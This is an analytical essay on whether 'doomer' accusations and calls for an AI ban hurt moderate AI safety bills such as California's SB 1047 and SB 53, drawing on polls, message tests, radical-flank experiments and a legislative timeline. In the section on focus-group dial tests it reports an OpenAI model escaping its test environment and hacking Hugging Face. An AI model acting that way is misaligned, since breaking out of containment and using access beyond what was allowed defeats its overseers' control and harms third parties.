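Some industry figures had already linked doomers to violence after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in spring 2026. They included Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and they blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recent book about how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

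This was a more serious charge than fear-mongering, and it had some basis. Someone who keeps hearing that a few companies are about to kill everyone might decide that violence is justified. But the account is weak evidence of what caused the attack, and millions of people have heard similar warnings without attacking anyone.

Lehane was also criticising rhetoric rather than a bill. No prominent opponent seems to have gone on to argue that legislators should not reward a violent movement by passing its safety laws. The same article reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were calling AI safety supporters "doomers" and accusing them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that favoured Anthropic. The PACs' complaint was about competition and did not mention violence.

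The article offers some evidence that the fight affected policymakers. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thought the money behind the two camps had polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embraced or resisted AI safety, and neglected AI's effects on civil rights. She was in neither camp, which makes her more credible than most witnesses, but she gave no example of a bill that this had harmed.

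### Trump's change of tone

On September 14, six days after Coxon's post, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He has often used that word for claims he blames on his opponents. His remark spread the doomer charge further than Sacks or any podcast could. It was also cruder than Lofgren's description of existential risks as hypothetical, because it accused people of lying, while hers left room for better evidence.

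Trump softened his position within weeks. In early October the White House set up its Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. That same week Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). His committee had approved the 2025 moratorium, and critics of SB 1047 had attacked that bill over a "kill switch".

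In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. The election may have encouraged him to say so, but it can't explain the task force, which he had announced a month before. Coxon's post, the summer's hacking incident at OpenAI and polls on data centres could all plausibly have changed his mind, but he did not say which, if any, did.

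He still did not support regulation, though. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His opposition to robust regulation was close to what his administration had been saying since 2025, but his remark about "bad elements" is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

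## What do polls and experiments show about the effect on public opinion?

Most American voters want stricter AI rules than Trump does. More people backed moderate rules than opposed them in nearly every 2024 poll on SB 1047, and in national polls since. The one SB 1047 poll that found more opposition than support used a question slanted heavily against the bill, and even that question did not mention doomers.

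Polls like these can show that a bill was popular, but not whether it would have been more popular without the calls for a ban. Finding that out would take an experiment in which some people hear about a call for a ban before judging a bill and others don't. Nobody seems to have run one on an AI bill. The nearest evidence comes from a few polls with unusual wording, some tests of alarming messages, and two experiments about animal rights and climate groups.

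### The rival polls on SB 1047

| When (2024) | Sponsor | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | – |
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% | – |
| September 13–14 | AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |

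The May and late August figures come from The American Prospect, which also identified the chamber as the sponsor of the hostile poll. A seventh poll, in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), covered voters nationwide, so it is weak evidence of Californians' views. Its sponsor also co-sponsored the bill.

Wording probably explains most of the gap between the chamber's poll and the rest. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording of five questions that the pollster asked 1,005 likely voters. Before mentioning the bill, he told them that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is hard to believe in a state with about 18 million jobs. He then said that SB 1047 might drive jobs away and could fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for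 ignoring "state bureaucrats", although the bill's $100 million floor exempted almost all startups. He left out the safety tests, the disasters they were meant to prevent and every argument in the bill's favour.

A spokeswoman for the chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. A Democratic strategist with no role in the bill was surprised that such a question had produced only 46% opposition.

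Rosenblatt could have made the bill sound as bad as he liked, and his question brought up startups, bureaucrats and lost jobs. It didn't mention doomers, and neither did Think Big's advertisements against Alex Bores. That doesn't prove the "doomer" label would have failed with voters.

The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, campaigns for regulation and says it wants to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". But of these surveys, its July poll, *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), came closest to including the charge that the bill's supporters were doomers. The institute told 1,000 Californians that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", and that the bill would create red tape and hit small developers hardest. Respondents still supported the bill by 59% to 20%, and more thought it was not aggressive enough (25%) than too aggressive (14%).

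So a majority can back a bill even after hearing its supporters called scaremongers. It is unclear whether the accusation reduced support, because everyone in the poll heard it, along with several objections about business. The question also didn't mention a ban. Opponents could have linked the poll's publicity to one, since the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, released the results on its own site in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

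The September poll is the best guide to what Californians thought. Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, wrote the questions with Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the first question in full. The question described the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits, then gave the opponents' case about open-source AI and the concentration of power, followed by the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

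That question gave the supporters' arguments last, which may have helped them a little. Ball had argued only a month earlier that the bill reflected its backers' wider aims, but none of the opposing arguments in the institute's summary is about the backers. He may have thought other objections were stronger, or Colson may not have agreed to include that one.

Voters did respond to names. When the pollsters listed prominent people and groups on each side, the bill's lead shrank from 37 points to 15, with 48% siding with supporters and 33% with critics. Support was 18 points lower among Democrats than in the first question, but only six points lower among Republicans. The listed critics included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, San Francisco's Democratic mayor, so some Democrats may have been following their own politicians. The question also gave different arguments from the first one, which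 could account for part of the drop. Still, the result is some evidence that people judge a bill partly by who is associated with it, as argument by association assumes.

People also didn't hold these opinions very firmly. In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it and 38% weren't sure. Rosenblatt found that voters preferred federal AI policy to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. A good slogan from either side might have moved people this uncertain.

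### Would voters mind a link to a ban?

Tying a bill to a ban only hurts the bill if people dislike the ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests that many voters dislike having no rules a good deal more. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
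|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. That is stricter than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Most voters preferred standards to this ban, but most also preferred the ban to doing nothing. An opponent who warned that a bill might lead to a ban would therefore be warning them about their second choice. Voters might have answered differently if the question had described the ban more harshly, for example by mentioning the 20-year prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill.

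The institute varied the wording of its questions to see whether support for federal oversight would change. Across eight versions, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. None of the versions included an attack on supporters' motives. The survey's description of its questions includes slower innovation as an objection but does not mention doomers.

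Other answers in the same survey show how much the format of a question matters. 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. That is close to what the 2025 superintelligence petition demanded, yet only 21% chose a ban over standards. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, so the 82% probably overstates support for prohibition. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative came with rules.

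Pollsters with less of a stake in the question also find support for regulation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults. Two in three said the government had done too little about AI, with almost no gap between the parties. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters, and 50% of Republicans, opposed putting a federal moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill.

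Academic research using a more careful method found the same preference, but it looked smaller. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals roughly 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference, but respondents with high incomes, high education and professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety.

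That last result is a reason not to assume that legislators and donors think like voters. The 12-point gap is also a correction to figures like 78% to 8%, though the two measure different things. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than frontier models, and their proposals had no sponsors whom respondents might have disliked.

Ordinary news about AI can also raise support for a ban without help from ban campaigners. In an experiment for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 38% of Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who did not. In a follow-up, among people who had not read about these uses, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats wanted a stop. These are large minorities for a policy more extreme than almost anything in the 2023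 letter or the later petitions. Many voters evidently don't regard stopping AI as a fringe idea, so accusing someone of wanting to stop it is a weaker insult.

### Do warnings of catastrophe put people off?

Calling someone a doomer attacks their belief about catastrophe as well as their policy, so the label could still work on people who don't mind a ban but find talk of extinction silly. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, shows how the label might work and where it might fail. Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down to show how they felt about a message as they heard it.

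In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI might cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident. After hearing about it, they stopped treating the future dangers as implausible "fearmongering".

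Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, an opponent's charge of fearmongering could persuade people that doomers are wrong about extinction, at least until something bad happens, without turning them against a moderate bill.

These were small discussions, and Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or name a client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the hacking story may not explain all of the improvement.

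In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a much larger trial to test which warnings make people act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act on them. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Job losses scored 58 and harm to relationships 38. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

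The index compares the themes with each other, so a score of 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers were willing to act. It also doesn't mean that extinction warnings put readers off regulation, since a message can fail to inspire people without making them hostile. Social Change Lab designed its research to help campaigners choose messages, as its funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, makes clear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises campaigners to talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. That may be good advice for safety groups, but opponents of SB 1047 needed voters to turn against the bill, and low enthusiasm for extinction warnings wouldn't have been enough.

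Zoe Lofgren's milder complaint, that existential risk distracts from present harms, has had a more direct test. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The review notes that legislatures and funders might still get distracted even if individual readers don't. A committee has limited time to divide between the two issues.

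### The radical flank effect

None of these studies included both a radical group and a moderate one. Researchers who study protest movements have done that to examine the radical flank effect, in which radicals may make moderates look reasonable by contrast or make the whole movement look extreme.

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", found in 1984 that moderate Black civil rights organisations received more money as radical ones emerged. But he had to estimate or leave out nearly half of the income data. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in historical cases, since radicals may turn to drastic methods because moderates are already winning.

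Some people in AI policy expect radical demands to backfire. In *tlevin's shortform*, the forum user tlevin argued that safety advocates rely too much on the idea that such demands widen the range of acceptable policies. He thought they can also make "your allies, and your ideas look unreasonable", but added that he knew of little systematic evidence on either side.

The best evidence comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), because it tested the effects of a radical group's aims separately from those of its tactics. It reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group that had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or aggressive tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose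 description was the same for everyone.

The animal rights group's moderate aim was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and its radical aim was to end all human use of animals for food. The peaceful version of the group held marches and teach-ins, while activists in the aggressive version blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on meat lorries, and some advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and its aggressive version threw stones at company employees' cars.

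The table shows average support for the second, moderate group:

| What participants read about first | Animal rights (scale of 1 to 7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, aggressive tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, aggressive tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When one group used aggressive tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both effects were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims had no clear effect on support in either experiment. The results did not differ by party.

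Most people campaigning for an AI ban are peaceful but have radical aims, so the first two rows are the closest match. In both experiments, the moderate group did slightly better after people read about peaceful radicals, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the four groups in the climate experiment were about the same size, the true effect of peaceful radicals was probably between a loss of two points and a gain of five or six on a 100-point scale. Any harm to moderates was therefore probably small.

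Participants disliked the radical aims but didn't hold them against the second group. In the animal rights experiment, their support for the first group averaged 2.53 out of 7 when it wanted to end all use of animals for food, and 4.46 when its aims were moderate.

These findings may not apply to SB 1047, mainly because nobody in the experiments told participants that the two groups were really the same, as opponents of AI bills have done. Simpson and colleagues suggest that if opponents can convince the public that moderates and radicals belong together, the benefit could shrink or even become a harm, but they did not test this. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and the researchers thought a longer gap might have produced less favourable results.

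The invented groups also had different names and no members in common. In AI, Yoshua Bengio signed the ban calls and supported the moderate bill, so an opponent can point to a real connection between them. The experiments measured support for groups rather than for the bills legislators vote on. Simpson and colleagues did ask about climate policy too, and found that the radical group's tactics did not reduce support for it.

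*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a newer British trial, used 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests. It compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 people who had read none. Readers came to see the environment as a more important issue, and the effects overall were mixed but mostly positive. Some of the articles presumably quoted the protesters' critics, which makes the trial more realistic. But it studied disruptive tactics, so its results may not apply to signing an open letter.

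### The experiment nobody seems to have run

An experiment could settle a good part of this fairly cheaply. Everyone would read the same neutral description of a moderate bill, say one that requires safety plans and makes developers liable for disasters. Researchers would then vary two things at random:

- Half the participants would read a short news item about a campaign to ban superintelligence. The other half would read an unrelated item of the same length.
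- Half would read that opponents call the bill's supporters "doomers" who want to ban AI. The other half would read an ordinary objection, such as the cost to startups.

Almost any criticism will probably reduce support for a bill, so to show that the doomer charge is especially effective, researchers have to compare it with an ordinary objection. The July 2024 poll could not make that comparison because it gave every respondent both kinds of criticism at once.

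This design produces four groups. Among people who read the ordinary objection, researchers could compare those who did and didn't read about a ban call to see whether the call by itself helps or hurts a moderate bill. Among people who read no news of a ban call, they could compare the two objections to see whether "doomer" works better than "bad for startups". They could then check whether the doomer charge does more damage when people have just read about a real ban campaign. If it does, ban campaigners are helping the bill's opponents; if it doesn't, opponents could do as much damage by using the word without a real campaign to point to.

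Researchers should also ask whether participants think the bill would lead to a ban, since the charge is meant to create that belief. They should ask everyone again two weeks later, because people may have forgotten by then which group supported which policy.

The sample would have to be large. If 60% of people support the bill, reliably detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500 people in each of the four groups, or 6,000 in all. Testing whether a real ban call makes the charge five points more damaging would take about twice as many, which is more than any of the SB 1047 polls had but fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

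An experiment on voters can't show how the people who mattered most in Sacramento would respond. Opponents mostly used the doomer argument with reporters and others who follow policy closely, and a legislative aide may react quite differently from someone who has never heard the word "doomer." Researchers could run the same experiment on aides but would struggle to recruit enough of them. With 200 in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, and a much smaller difference might change a close vote.

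## How did supporters of moderate bills respond?

Without an experiment like that, supporters of moderate bills had to guess how much the "doomer" charge was hurting them. They talked less about extinction, cut ties that looked bad, asked for weaker laws and found allies outside the AI safety movement. Each of these responses had drawbacks. Supporters still disagree about whether the people demanding a pause made their job harder.

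### Hackers instead of the Terminator

In August 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting for its Assembly vote, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said people could support it without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. He talked instead about biological weapons and hackers or foreign states taking down critical infrastructure. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* also quotes Wiener arguing that the bill simply required labs to do safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform".

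KQED's reporter made a similar point, quoting the 2023 pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and noting that some people who had raised such concerns were now dismissing them as science fiction. Here a call for a ban made the critics of a moderate bill look inconsistent, although the article didn't mention that the letter had asked for a pause.

Calvin's message fitted the bill's text, but it did not address the objection of Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive. Ng complained to KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Nobody had yet used AI to cause a disaster on the scale the bill described, so a biological attack was still hypothetical, even if it sounded less like science fiction. The new message also raised questions about supporters' candour, because some of the bill's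 hardest-working backers cared mainly about extinction. That is why Chau could call the talk of national security a pivot.

Supporters also called the bill "light-touch". In Hyperdimensional, Ball replied that it combined liability, audits, a new regulator, whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and customer checks at data centres, and that only liability had received much public debate. His objection to the slogan was fair, though most of the bill's duties would have fallen on a handful of companies.

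### Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further and removed one ground for attack. Six days after Pirate Wires (2024) raised a possible conflict of interest over his safety company, Gray Swan, the company announced that he would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser (Gray Swan, 2024).

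In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander valued the shares Hendrycks divested at about $20 million. Alexander supported Hendrycks, and shares in a newly launched company are hard to value, but the divestment was probably a large sacrifice. It addressed the specific charge against Hendrycks. When Fortune (2024) mentioned the criticism that November, it also reported the divestment.

But opponents had other complaints about Hendrycks, which he couldn't resolve by giving up his shares. In August, Ball brought up the center's donors and its part in drafting SB 1047, and referred readers to the Pirate Wires investigation for the full story.

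### From liability to disclosure

Wiener first scaled back his bill in August 2024, when he dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. He told KQED that he did this largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom during a massive budget deficit. The division would have cost the state money, so dropping it is weak evidence that the "doomer" label had hurt the bill.

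He gave up much more in 2025, when he based SB 53 on disclosure instead of liability. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended a social media message about the bill with "No liability". SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for breaking the law's rules, for example by failing to report a serious incident, but it creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. The state therefore does not have the power SB 1047 would have given it to make a careless developer pay for a disaster.

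It is unclear how much the attacks on the bill's backers led them to ask for less. The California State Senate press release credits the recommendations of a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto. Wiener may simply have been writing a bill that the governor would sign. The smaller request didn't end the attacks, since the White House's leaked draft order dismissed SB 53 as speculative too.

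### Actors, unions and Republicans

SB 1047 had allies outside the safety movement as early as April 2024, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed labour organisations among the bill's supporters. Encode Justice later recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Alexander thought the union's letter to Newsom read as if the union would support almost any bill against AI, although the signers of a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. An actor worried about voice cloning would have gained little from SB 1047, so these supporters were likely to ask for other laws as well.

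The largest effort to win over conservatives came from Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. In July 2026 it launched a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). More than $7 million of that went to advertising for lawmakers including Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds.

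The group also planned advertisements for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology, and for members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill. A Republican could apparently qualify through their position on chip exports or states' rights, without having backed a safety test. Stewart accused AI companies of telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation". Deseret News (2026) reported that he believed in a "middle way" between innovation and regulation. The article was about a Utah congressional race in which one candidate wanted a moratorium on new AI infrastructure.

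Carson tried to counter Leading the Future's threat against legislators by promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). A week earlier, Alex Bores had lost his primary despite millions of dollars of such support, so some legislators may have doubted how much it would help them.

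Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in 2026, and Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the whole network as funded mainly by the company. It also notes that the nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, and that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit it. Safety advocates got a campaign that could reach Republicans without talking about doom, but Anthropic's funding made the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe.

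### Ball's warning about allies

After the SB 1047 veto, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast close to effective altruism, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front". It would push for a much broader bill that also dealt with disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that this could well succeed, given public opinion, but that AI safety would then become "the 'anti-AI' movement it is often accused of being by its opponents". He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

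Saying that the movement could still "become" anti-AI implied that the accusation was not yet true, a significant concession from someone who had been so suspicious of the bill's backers.

Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten that the left had changed as well. He did not want to become a socialist, but socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 more fairly than he expected. He thought the views of people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones were starting to converge. The fight had also shown socialists that doomers would stand up to big technology companies.

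Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the movement will never have more power than the industry's money unless it joins with other constituencies. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, wanted advocates to "run full speed ahead" towards parents worried about their children and people worried about data centres.

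The best reply comes from Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, who argued in *Press Play To Continue* that workers, environmentalists and critics of big technology companies all have larger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. If a coalition of these groups has to drop something, it will probably drop the measures against catastrophe. He thought the coalition against preemption had worked because people can oppose a law for different reasons, but have to choose between their demands when they write one.

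Safety advocates ended up following both pieces of advice. SB 53 was close to the narrow bill Ball had recommended, while the campaign against the federal moratorium looked more like the popular front Wiblin had advised.

### The dispute over pause campaigns

Advocates have argued about the pause itself since 2023. In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) compared AI campaigners with NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), people who oppose new building near their homes. NIMBYs say new houses should be affordable and shouldn't destroy habitats, and rarely say they are against houses altogether. Such conditions are hard to argue with, and enough of them can stop a development. Clare thought pause campaigners could learn from this.

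His comparison also suggests the best answer to him, which is that others call these people NIMBYs anyway and suspect that their conditions are an excuse. Opponents of SB 1047 said much the same about its safety requirements.

Leicht made the fullest case that pause campaigns give opponents an easy target. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he warned that a popular movement "creates ammunition". He argued that protests attract extreme allies and overzealous statements, which opponents can then blame on policy groups, especially if the same donors fund both. He accepted that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He wanted donors and respectable organisations to keep well away from movement-building.

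However, Leicht also reported that senior administration officials were already tracking AI safety funding and dismissing much of the advice they could link to its major funders, before the movement he feared had gained much momentum. If these officials objected to the donors rather than the protesters, a policy group would have gained little by shunning the protesters.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, has defended a division of labour in which outsiders make large demands while insiders negotiate for something smaller. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues give this idea only mild support.

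In spring 2026, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centres, Leicht objected that this radical flank had no friendly moderates it could help. Democratic moderates such as senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours, with insults like "idiocy" and "China First". He predicted that condemning the pause would become the easiest way for legislators to show that their own proposals weren't against technology.

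That prediction supports Elmore's side more than Leicht's. If a senator can make a testing bill look sensible by condemning a moratorium, the call for a moratorium has helped the testing bill, even if it hasn't made a pause more likely. Leicht also thought that transparency rules and whistleblower protections, his own first choice, were "going pretty well" while demands for a pause were spreading. But he was right that the two camps are hard to keep apart. Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind Sanders's bill, and that summer he appeared in Public First Action's ads.

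Alexander's experience supports the view that opponents will attack moderate bills whether or not supporters distance themselves from pause campaigners. Opponents had called SB 1047 a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulators. Google, Meta and OpenAI then opposed the bill, yet Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he didn't think any opponent had admitted the mistake or dropped the charge. He was not neutral and gave no count. But people who keep making a charge after such good evidence against it probably won't drop another because a safety group criticises PauseAI. Someone on Leicht's side could answer that an attack does more damage when it is partly true, as the alleged link to pause campaigners often is.

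The remaining argument is about honesty. Opponents can't expose campaigners for secretly wanting a pause if the campaigners say so openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has complained that people at other organisations share its views but water them down in public, and Chau used that complaint against SB 1047. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, which made it hard for outsiders "to know how much to trust stated motivations".

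But many moderates aren't hiding their views. Leicht sincerely opposes a pause, though he told ChinaTalk that a coordinated slowdown might work. Someone who wants a pause can also honestly back a disclosure law, as long as she doesn't deny wanting the pause. The objection applies only to people who privately want a ban but deny it, and outsiders have no good way to count them.

### Did opponents drop the label?

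No prominent opponent seems to have stopped calling a group "doomers" because the group disowned a ban or an extreme ally. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, and Anthropic never asked for a ban, but industry super PACs kept calling AI safety supporters in general "doomers".

Safety groups have also disowned violent language and acts. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, according to Transformer. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

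After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" all violence. But the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on its chat server, and Lehane and others blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" generally. The server was open to anyone, so the messages are weak evidence against PauseAI, but they still connected the group to the suspect despite its condemnation.

Opponents' reactions may be a poor measure of whether distancing worked, since opponents gain nothing by dropping a useful insult. Distancing was probably aimed more at legislators and reporters, and the results with them look mixed. Fortune's readers learned about Hendrycks's divestment, and Public First Action could campaign for conservative senators, but Trump's officials were still dismissing advice they could trace to safety donors. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare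 how often opponents used the label against groups that rejected calls for a ban and against similar groups that said nothing about them.

Ball came closest to changing his tone. The day after the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he hoped he and the safety movement could reach "some sort of consensus" on audits or transparency. But his side had just won and had little to lose by being generous.

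## Did moderate bills fare worse as ban calls grew louder?

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which contained the transparency rules Ball had hoped for but not the audits. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and by December 2026 members of Congress were proposing much stronger ones. Calls for a ban grew louder over the same period. If those calls were hurting moderate bills, fewer should have passed, or the ones that passed should have been weaker.

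State legislators got laws signed after scaling back what they asked for. In Congress, the proposals have become stronger, but none has passed.

### The order of events

The table lists only the most prominent ban calls.

| When | Ban calls | Moderate bills |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay, PauseAI | – |
| February–September 2024 | Nothing on the scale of 2023 | SB 1047 passes, and Newsom vetoes it |
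| September 2025 | – | California's SB 53 becomes law |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | – |
| December 2025 | Sanders calls for a halt to new data centres | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | Sanders introduces his data-centre bill | – |
| June–July 2026 | – | Obernolte–Trahan draft, then the FRONTIER Act; Illinois's SB 315 becomes law |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill, Coxon's post | Senate talks speed up, then stall |
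| November–December 2026 | – | Newsom's new recommendations; SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act |

SB 1047 failed during a lull in calls for a ban, when the best-known ones were more than a year old. Wiener finished weakening its successor, SB 53, before the superintelligence statement came out, so neither that statement nor anything later can explain why he weakened it. The 2023 calls could still explain it, if their effect lasted that long.

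Of the three state laws, Illinois's is the strictest on audits, and it came after Sanders had introduced his data-centre bill. If ban calls weakened moderate bills, one would expect the opposite, but three laws are far too few to establish a trend. Nobody seems to have measured how loud the ban calls were, so that is also a matter of judgement.

### What SB 53 lost

The table compares SB 1047 as it passed in August 2024 with SB 53 as the California Legislature enacted it.

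| Clause | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Disasters covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | None |
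| Release | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for later violations | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors |

The maximum penalty fell more from SB 1047 to SB 53 than is clear from the percentages CIO Dive gives for SB 1047. That bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. For a $1 billion model, it would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit. But the state could have collected SB 1047's penalties only in serious cases, such as an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53's smaller fines also apply to a company that fails to publish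 a required document.

One clause in SB 53 partly replaces the lost duties. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its own safety framework, so the state can fine a company that breaks its own rules. But this gives the state fewer rules to enforce against a careless company than against a cautious one. For instance, the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but a company could apparently comply by describing very little use of them.

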